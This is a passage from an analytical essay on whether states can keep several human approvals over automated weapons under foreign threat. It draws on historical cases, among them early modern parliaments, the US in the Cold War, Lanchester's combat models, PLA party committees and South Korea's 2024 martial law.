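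Tilly reports that British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level. Britain's government needed consent to tax and still raised more than France's, which did not, probably because taxpayers and lenders trusted the British government more. This counts against the idea that shared control always weakens a state in war, although Parliament was voting on budgets, which it could debate for weeks.

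### A test on 101 territories

*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) uses data to test the connection between war and shared control. In late medieval Europe, parliaments controlled the extra taxes that wars required, while kings decided how to spend the money. An expensive war therefore needed the consent of both, an early form of distributed approval, though over money rather than force. Parliaments often refused because they could not make a king spend the money as promised, or even audit him. After 1500, as victory came to depend more on money, these deadlocks became more dangerous. They could be resolved if either the king took over taxation or parliament took over spending.

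The researchers followed 101 territories in nine western European monarchies from 1500 to 1800. They recorded about 190 major attempts to reduce a parliament's power over taxes, counting those that succeeded and those that provoked a rebellion. They compared each territory with itself over time, adjusting for Europe-wide changes in each year, trends within each monarchy, casualties, defeats and urbanization.

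The chance of such an attempt in a given year was 3.6 percentage points higher if a monarch had been at war throughout the previous decade than if he had been at peace throughout. If the peacetime chance were zero, ten years at that rate would give a 31 percent chance of at least one attempt (1 − 0.964¹⁰). By 1789, kings had taken full control of taxes and spending in more than half of the territories, and parliaments had done so in 10 percent. Fewer than 40 percent still divided the two powers.

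Cox and colleagues think kings usually won because a king could act alone and take on one territory at a time, while a parliament's defenders had to organize. Parliaments gained control of spending only through force, as in the Dutch Revolt and England's Glorious Revolution. A president would have the same advantage over a panel of five approvers.

This is good evidence that war endangers shared control, but it does not isolate the effect of foreign threats. A war a king started counts the same as one his enemies forced on him, and an ambitious king might both fight more and seize more power at home. The main estimate also leaves out 20 territories that never had such a reform, so it may exaggerate the effect of war on a typical territory.

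Most of the territories that kept both vetoes were on the edges of their kingdoms, where local elites had little to gain from the king's wars or to fear from his defeat. Their number is therefore weak evidence that a state in serious danger can keep its checks.

### The United States in the Cold War

The Cold War was a better test of Lasswell's idea. The United States faced a hostile Soviet Union for more than 40 years, and for most of that time Soviet bombers or missiles could have destroyed American cities.

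| What Lasswell described | What happened in the United States, 1945–1991 |
|---|---|
| Plebiscites replace elections | Elections took place on schedule |
| One legal party, or none | Two parties alternated in the presidency |
| Legislatures disappear or merely ratify | Congress kept control of military budgets and rejected some major programs |
| Everyone has to work for the state | The government drafted men into the military from 1948 to 1973 but did not conscript civilian labor |
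| Rulers rely on war scares | Politicians and officers sometimes exaggerated Soviet strength |

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) examines how the United States raised money and soldiers between 1945 and about 1961, and how it directed resources to arms production, research and defense industries. In all five areas, influential people proposed plans that would have required a more powerful state, and they lost. For example, President Harry Truman asked Congress in 1945 to make military training compulsory for young men, but Congress never put the plan into effect.

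Friedberg gives two main reasons. The separation of powers gave opponents many opportunities to block such plans, and a widespread belief in limited government, shared by many senior officials, weakened anyone whose proposals looked "statist". He acknowledges that some opponents were protecting their own interests and that many of the southern Democrats among them were defending racial segregation.

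Other historians think that the United States did become a garrison state, a view that the Claremont Review of Books contrasts with Friedberg's. Friedberg agrees that the state grew, but argues that it grew much less than many influential people thought it had to. The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the American state of 1960 with, since it was enormous by the standards of 1930 but modest next to the Soviet state.

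The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued instead that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to build the world's most formidable military. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons were compatible with several strategies, some of which would have required far more from society. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but built a much more intrusive state. This is a good answer to the claim that the technology determined the outcome, but nuclear weapons may still have made restraint easier.

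They also moved power in the opposite direction from the one Friedberg describes. Congress kept its hold on taxes and the draft, but the authority to launch nuclear weapons went to the president alone. Congress had power over the president when he needed money or soldiers from it, and a launch required no more of either. An automated army would still need a budget, but once Congress had paid for it, the president would need few recruits to use it. The Cold War therefore gives reason to hope that legislatures can survive a long foreign threat, but much less reason to hope that they can control the fastest weapons.

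### Obedient armies and lasting emergencies

Michael Desch, an American political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lasswell about soldiers. In *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), he argued that civilians control an army best when the state faces a serious foreign threat and little danger at home. A foreign enemy turns officers' attention outward, brings civilians with defense experience into office, and gives both groups a common goal. Danger at home draws the army into politics.

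Desch judged civilian control by who prevailed when civilian leaders and officers disagreed. By this measure, American presidents had more trouble with their generals after the Soviet threat disappeared, as when officers resisted Bill Clinton's 1993 plan to let openly gay people serve. This is evidence against the idea that foreign danger leads to military rule. It is less reassuring about civilian leaders, because an army that always obeys the president counts as fully under civilian control but would also obey him if he attempted a coup.

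In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government expanded in each major crisis of the twentieth century and then shrank, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. The officials and businesses that benefited from new powers defended them, and the public got used to them. In 1917, for instance, Congress gave the president powers over trade and finance for use against wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same law in 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks.

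Foreign threats have led U.S. presidents to declare emergencies that give them special powers and can last for decades. Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. A Senate committee found in 1973 that it was still in force, along with three others, and that about 470 provisions of law gave presidents special powers in an emergency. Congress passed a law in 1976 to end the old emergencies and require presidents to renew any later ones every year. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times.

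Armies do not always stay large after a war. The American military had about 12 million members in 1945 and roughly 1.5 million two years later, because voters wanted the soldiers home and paying them was expensive. A suspended approval rule would be more like an emergency power than like an army. Keeping it suspended costs no money, so no budget committee would have a reason to ask why the rule had not been restored.

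### Who gains from an exaggerated threat

Tilly compared governments with gangsters who sell protection. He considered a protector legitimate if he did not create the danger, but a racketeer if he created it and then charged for relief. By that standard, a government runs a racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own actions. Tilly gave the example of a prince who can keep order and hold off enemies for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes for that purpose and keeps the difference as profit.

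An exaggerated "automation gap" could bring power as well as money. A leader could use it to justify removing veto holders, military services to ask for larger budgets, and companies to sell drones and software. A rival might encourage the exaggeration because it would seem more frightening if it could fire instantly than if its officers had to confer first. If a government dropped its own approval requirements because of a rumor, its rival might do the same, which would help make the threat real. The government could then cite the rival's decision as proof that it had been right.

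Opponents of military spending can also misuse threats. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* recounts that critics of American intervention in the world wars warned that it would turn the country into a garrison state. Supporters replied that a German conquest of Europe would have that effect, because the United States would then have to mobilize permanently. Veto holders who want to protect their positions likewise have a reason to dismiss evidence that a rival has automated.

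A source's interests affect how far its report should change an estimate. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's weapons now fire without human approval. A leader who wants to remove approvals always reports this when it is true, and also reports it 40 percent of the time when it is false. The leader's report should raise the estimate only to 52 percent. If independent analysts also always reported it when it was true, but only 5 percent of the time when it was false, their report should raise the estimate to 90 percent.

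### Checking the claim

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Officials forecast that it would have well over 100 by mid-1961, and some Air Force estimates were higher. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of spy plane photographs, but he kept the flights secret and so could not use his best evidence in public. By September 1961, American analysts had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

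Photographs could settle that question because missiles are easy to see and count. Approval software is harder to observe, so an exaggerated automation gap could last longer, with only indirect evidence, such as the pace of a rival's exercises, to correct it. Outsiders should also distinguish what a rival's weapons can do from what its commanders allow, since crews can leave an automatic mode switched off.

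Another way to test a claim about a threat is to compare the threat with the proposed remedy. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. The general in charge claimed that people there were signaling to Japanese ships by radio, although the Federal Communications Commission had found no such signals. If ancestry had been the danger, the government would have acted first in Hawaii, which was closer to Japan and had already been attacked, and where more than a third of residents were of Japanese descent. Yet the authorities interned only 1 or 2 percent of them, partly because the islands' economy depended on their work.

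Several institutions also consented to the internment. Roosevelt ordered it, Congress made it a crime to disobey, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans by 6 votes to 3 in 1944. The government's lawyers did not clearly tell the justices that other agencies had contradicted the general's account. A commission set up by Congress concluded in 1983 that military necessity had not justified the policy. Approvers who depend on the executive for their facts can consent to the abuse they are supposed to stop, so they need their own analysts and access to secret intelligence.

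The same comparison would expose a leader who cited a rival's automated missiles as a reason to remove a judge's veto over drones in the capital. Proposing an expiry date would also help test the leader's motives, since a leader mainly worried about a particular enemy has less reason to insist on a permanent change.

### When the threat is real

Poland shows that a state under foreign threat can lose its independence by keeping its vetoes. From 1652, a single deputy in its parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles valued this as protection against a tyrannical king, but the veto made it very hard to raise taxes for a larger army, and Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to use it. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of Poland among themselves.

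Hintze and Ertman interpret Poland differently. According to Bendix, Hintze thought that weak outside pressure in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries let powerful Polish families fight one another instead of building a strong state. Ertman stresses that the nobles kept blocking reform even under grave military threat, according to the London Review of Books. Both may be right for different periods, because habits formed while Poland was relatively safe could have survived into a time when they were dangerous.

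Hungary's nobles also resisted a stronger central government, and Ottoman armies crushed the country in the early sixteenth century. No one can know whether either state would have survived with fewer vetoes, because both had much stronger neighbors. Britain's success suggests that Poland's problem was requiring unanimous consent. The British Parliament could also refuse money for a war, but it decided by majority, so no foreign government could paralyze it by bribing one member.

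Friedberg similarly thinks the consequences could have been catastrophic if the most determined opponents of a strong state had won every argument after 1945. But even in hindsight, the size of the threat is uncertain. He thinks it possible that Soviet leaders were much less willing to take risks than American planners feared, and that a far smaller force would have deterred them.

Approvers who hear that a rival has automated will usually have to act under that kind of uncertainty. At the 52 percent estimate in the earlier example, ignoring the warning would be reckless if the rival could destroy the country's air bases in an hour. The approvers could let missile defenses fire automatically for 30 days while independent analysts checked the evidence. If the warning proved false, the country would have run a higher risk of accidents for a month. Removing every approval requirement on the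 same evidence could be much harder to undo, because the leader who gained sole control of the weapons would also decide whether to give it up.

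## When a state could keep several vetoes while its rivals automate

Even if a rival really has automated, a state could keep its approvals and accept some disadvantage in combat. Armies have won wars with worse tanks or less experienced pilots because they had enough other advantages. Whether a state could survive slower decisions depends on how much the delay weakens it and what other advantages it has to compensate.

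### Trading speed for numbers

Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far numbers can make up for quality. In his model, two forces fight, and each unit can fire at any unit on the other side. If A and B are the numbers of units still fighting on each side, and a and b are the rates at which each of those units destroys targets, the first side loses units at a rate of b × B and the second at a rate of a × A. It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. Under this "square law", a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more and takes longer to destroy.

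Suppose a rival has 1,000 drones that attack without approval, and waiting for approvals makes a state's own drones 20 percent less effective. The state needs 1,118 drones for an even fight, 12 percent more than its rival, because 0.8 × 1,118² is about 1,000². If waiting halves their effectiveness, it needs 41 percent more than its rival.

The same handicap matters much more when the two sides have equal numbers. If each side had 1,000 drones and fought to the finish, the state whose drones were 20 percent less effective would lose all of them, while its rival would have 447 left. Requiring approvals could therefore decide an otherwise even battle, although the handicap is fairly cheap to offset.

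Waiting for approval reduces a drone's effectiveness more if the drone would otherwise attack more often. If it takes ten minutes to find, reach and strike each target, waiting 47 seconds for three of five approvers cuts the drone's rate of attack by 7 percent, and the state needs 4 percent more drones to compensate. If each attack would otherwise take one minute, waiting 137 seconds for all five approvers cuts the rate by 70 percent, and the state needs 81 percent more drones. These figures assume enough approvers to avoid a queue and leave out any benefit from approvers stopping attacks on friendly forces.

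The square law fits real battles poorly. J. H. Engel, an American analyst, found in 1954 that it matched American losses on Iwo Jima well, but he had daily figures for only one side. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the square law nor Lanchester's linear law fits the campaign's data. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fit particularly well or consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data that failed to establish the square law. At least three of the nine used the same battle, Kursk, so the tests are less independent than the institute suggests.

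The linear law applies to forces that fire blindly into an area or fight one opponent at a time. Under this law, strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square, so a slower state needs a larger numerical advantage.

| Loss of effectiveness | Extra units needed, square law | Extra units needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 41% | 100% |
| 90% | 216% | 900% |

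Both laws assume that losses build up gradually, but a missile attack can be closer to all or nothing. Suppose an enemy fires 12 missiles at four ships, and any hit disables a ship. If each ship can shoot down three missiles, all four survive. If waiting for approval means each ship can shoot down only two, the fleet loses a third of its defensive fire, and the four missiles that get through may disable every ship. Six ships would have stopped all 12 missiles even with the delay. But if the delay keeps ships from firing in time at all, adding more only gives the enemy more targets.

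### Whether competition forces imitation

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known reason to expect full automation to spread once one state succeeds with it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no government stands above states to protect them, so those that fall behind suffer and the others copy the most successful. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied its general staff. Britain and the United States did not, Waltz argued, because they were outside the immediate competition.

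States often copy their rivals' methods late or not at all, as Taliaferro (2006) points out in *State building for future wars*. A vulnerable state may also respond with a different method.

Resende-Santos (2007) extended Waltz's theory to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which modeled their armies on European ones, starting with Chile. In *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, a chapter of the same book, he writes that Argentina relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began, though not for lack of money, since it was one of the richest countries in the world. In 1896 its war minister warned that it was no longer possible to "improvise armies as in the past", and Argentina then began to match its neighbor. The two countries settled their border dispute in 1902 without fighting. Argentina eventually responded, as Waltz's theory predicts, but its case also suggests that a state can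 have years to do so. It does not show how the delay would have affected Argentina in a war.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that an innovation spreads more slowly if it requires a lot of money or a reorganization of the military. Aircraft carriers required both, and most navies never learned to fight with them. Those navies instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, allied with the United States, or stopped competing at sea. A state facing fully automated drones could similarly buy jammers, decoys and shelters instead of copying them.

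A military that already has armed drones could remove an approval step without building anything, so the comparison with carriers is misleading in one respect. Making the drones reliable afterwards is harder. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become much harder to imitate than they were when Germany matched British battleships before 1914, because they are more complex. Their main example is fighter jets, and software may spread more easily. But a rival that automates before its software is ready could make mistakes that offset some of its advantage in speed.

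Horowitz also finds that older terrorist groups with several levels of decision-making and many veto points, such as the Provisional IRA, found it harder to adopt suicide bombing than newer groups did. Vetoes over the use of force might likewise make a military slower to change its methods, unless the state keeps the veto holders out of decisions about training and equipment.

### How often states disappear

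Waltz's argument is most worrying if states that fall behind cease to exist. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period, and states between two rivals were especially vulnerable. Since 1945, one country has rarely absorbed another. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months. About half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

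Fazal's statistical study *State Death in the International System* (2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) found no link, though it also counted groups that control territory without recognition. Winning wars was not linked to longer survival either. Losing them was more dangerous, according to a review of the book by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch. Both findings about war could be true if a draw is about as safe as a victory.

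This is less reassuring than it seems. States may have survived partly because they armed themselves or found allies, so their survival does not show that they could have done without either. Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) reports that the decline in the deaths of sovereign states after 1945 does not hold up in the developing world alone. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) says the norm against conquest is "now crumbling" and calls Russia's attempt to take all of Ukraine an outlier.

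A state can also be defeated without being destroyed. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Attackers increasingly pick small areas with few people and no garrison, take them quickly, and hope to avoid a war. Requiring approvals at the top could be a serious handicap here, because the attacker might be in place before anyone agreed to resist. A state could reduce the danger by stationing a garrison with permission to defend itself. Losing an uninhabited island would still do much less harm than losing the country, which weakens the premise that defeat is always worse than a coup.

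### Approvals in China's army

The handicap argument also holds only if rivals will drop their own approvals. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) already makes many decisions by committee. It belongs to the Communist Party, which places political officers beside commanders from the company level up. In regiments and larger units, these officers are called political commissars.

*Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Yuhan Lim, 2026) describes a system in which each regiment or larger unit has a party committee, and a standing committee of five or six leading members runs the unit from day to day. The commissar usually serves as the standing committee's secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The members decide all "major issues" together, including military ones, and the commander then carries out the military decisions. According to T2COM (2025), a US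 Army command, the commander and the commissar have equal authority and must agree on major decisions.

In an emergency the commander may act alone and report to the committee afterwards. Yuhan Lim, a major in Singapore's army, thinks it makes sense to share command when there is time and to let one person decide when there is not. But he thinks the PLA defines an emergency too vaguely for the switch to work well. A commander who expects criticism may also hesitate to act alone. CASI's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, a set of summaries of papers by American officers, mentions a Chinese officer whose superiors reprimanded him after he lost communications during an exercise and reached his objective by departing from the plan.

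China has loosened its approval rules for air defense, as NATO has over the Baltic states. One of the papers CASI summarizes reports that commanders of Chinese surface-to-air missile batteries may now fire on their own initiative, whereas they once had to wait for a division commander's order. Several of these papers are short student essays. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its committees would perform in one.

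Party leaders accept the delay because they worry about loyalty. According to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*, the PLA has been without this dual command only once, briefly in the late 1930s, and Mao Zedong restored it after disloyalty rose. Jaehwan Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, traces Chinese leader Xi Jinping's military reforms to similar concerns that the party had delegated too much authority to the army and supervised it too little.

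These committees are a poor model for distributed approval because they protect the party from its officers but give the public no protection from the party. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that only the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can mobilize the PLA. A regiment's committee has no right to veto his orders.

China's public statements on military automation are mixed. In July 2026 Xi told senior party leaders that the PLA should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", according to Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. Yet the PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise. Xi's purges have removed many experienced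 officers, and China is relying more on AI to make up for them, according to an article on The Runway, an Australian air force website. Lim's counts of the newspaper's assurances, published in War on the Rocks, come from keyword searches, so they measure what the PLA tells its officers, not how its weapons work.

The most likely outcome is partial automation. The South China Morning Post describes forward units of drones and robotic dogs that have more freedom to fire, while people at headquarters keep command. A state that requires several approvals would then face a fast enemy in individual fights, but not necessarily in decisions to start or widen a war.

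Fear of a coup can be a reason to remove human approvals as well as to keep them. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent a column toward Moscow, and many Russian soldiers did little to stop it. Vladimir Putin would have been safer that day with machines that obeyed only him, but in more danger if Wagner had controlled them. A ruler in his position has reason to remove the people who can refuse his orders while keeping the approvals that restrain everyone else.

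A state may also relax such approval requirements when a war goes badly. Saddam Hussein kept tight control over his generals early in the Iran–Iraq War, partly because he feared a coup. He gave them more freedom after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, and Iraq retook it two years later in about 36 hours. A state that plans in peacetime around a rival's slow approvals could therefore face a faster enemy later in a war.

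### How constrained governments fight

Democratic leaders need more people's consent to go to war than dictators do, and they have won a larger share of their wars. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted wars since 1816 and found that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started (14 of 15) and 63 percent of those in which they were the target (12 of 19). For dictatorships, the figures were 60 percent and 34 percent.

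Reiter and Stam offer two explanations. Leaders who can lose an election avoid wars they expect to lose, and soldiers from democracies show more initiative and are better led. The first explanation supports requiring approvals to start a war, since having to persuade others may stop a leader from starting a bad one. It offers little support for requiring them when a state is under attack, because the enemy has chosen when the war starts.

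Alexander Downes, another political scientist, challenged the result in a 2009 article, *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and classified states that joined a war later as targets. When Downes included draws and treated late joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. The original result also rested on so few wars that if democracies had started three more that ended in draws, their success rate would have fallen from 93 to 78 percent. Downes also pointed to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War in 1965 despite serious doubts about winning it, partly to protect his domestic program.

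Even Downes's figures show no sign that democracies do worse in war, which is evidence against the idea that shared control badly weakens a state at war. But most of these governments shared control over whether to fight and how to pay for it, and let commanders run the battles. Their record can't show how an army would do if five people had to approve each attack.

Germany has one of the strictest rules on entering a fight. In 1994 its Federal Constitutional Court held that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must consent before the government sends armed forces abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must specify the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops and how long they will stay. Legislators can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and they can recall the troops later. A small, low-risk deployment goes ahead after seven days unless a parliamentary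 group or 5 percent of members ask for a debate.

The government may act first if danger is imminent, but it must then ask for the Bundestag's consent without delay and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. In March 1997, before the law existed but under the same principle, German soldiers flew into Tirana, Albania, to evacuate foreigners as order collapsed. They came under fire and shot back. The Bundestag approved the operation six days later.

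Letting legislators vote after an operation has begun is a weak safeguard if the operation ends before they can vote. In February 2011 German planes evacuated 132 people from Libya, and the government never asked for parliament's approval. The constitutional court ruled in 2015 that the government did not need it, because the operation was over before legislators could have considered it, but that the government still had to inform them. An exchange between automated forces could be over in an hour, so in the fastest emergencies the government could be left with only a duty to inform legislators afterward.

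A chancellor can also pressure the approvers. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops against terrorism after September 11 with a vote of confidence in his government. He won with two votes more than he needed, because legislators in his coalition who opposed the deployment could block it only by bringing down their own government.

### Conditions for absorbing the delay

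Distance gives approvers time, but they lose that time if an attacker gets close unnoticed. Japanese aircraft carriers did this in December 1941, coming within about 400 kilometers of Pearl Harbor. An American radar crew detected the carriers' planes about 50 minutes before the attack, but the officer they telephoned assumed the planes were American bombers due that morning.

A state whose forces can survive a first strike can deliberate before it hits back. Such forces deter attackers, but they may not save the state's territory if deterrence fails. Much of Kuwait's air force escaped to Saudi Arabia when Iraq invaded in August 1990, and Iraq still occupied the country within about two days.

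Extra weapons can offset a moderate loss of effectiveness, but only if they survive until the approvers answer. In June 1967 Egypt had roughly twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but Israel destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft on the first day of the war, most of them on the ground.

Allies can respond while a state's own approvers are still conferring, or help it recover what it lost, but they can also decide not to. In 1938, France had a defense treaty with Czechoslovakia but joined Britain and Italy in letting Germany take the Czechoslovak borderlands, including most of the country's fortifications.

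A narrow exemption for urgent defense covers the cases in which waiting for approval would make defense impossible, but it can still lead a state into war by mistake. On the night of August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired for hours at North Vietnamese boats that were almost certainly not there. The destroyers were entitled to defend themselves, but President Johnson used the reported attack to justify air strikes. Three days later Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. An approval rule would therefore need to require someone to check the facts of a defensive incident before approvers consented to any larger use of force.

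Both the people who approve force and the people who carry it out also have to be reachable under attack. On September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney passed on authority to shoot down hijacked airliners shortly after 10:10 a.m., after the last of the four planes had crashed. The order reached the air defense headquarters responsible for the northeastern United States at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to the fighter pilots, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

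A state does not need all of these protections equally. Distance can partly make up for a lack of allies, and a large stock of weapons can partly make up for a lack of distance. A defensive exemption is harder to replace, because neither allies nor spare drones will stop a missile that arrives in 20 seconds. Most of these conditions matter much less when a state uses force at home.

The United States is well placed to keep several approvals for most decisions. It has an ocean on either side, missile submarines likely to survive a first strike, the world's largest military budget and many allies. Its bases in Japan and the Persian Gulf are more exposed and would need the exemption. Taiwan is in a much worse position. It is about 130 kilometers from China at the narrowest point of the strait, and might reasonably authorize far more in advance.

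South Korea has to guard against both a sudden attack and the misuse of force by its own president. Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the North Korean border and within artillery range, so its defenses cannot wait for a panel to approve each response. But on the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, and within three hours 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Automated forces under the president's control would have carried out his orders without delay or restraint. South Korea could let its defenses fire automatically at incoming rockets and still require several people outside the president's control to approve any other automated force in the capital.
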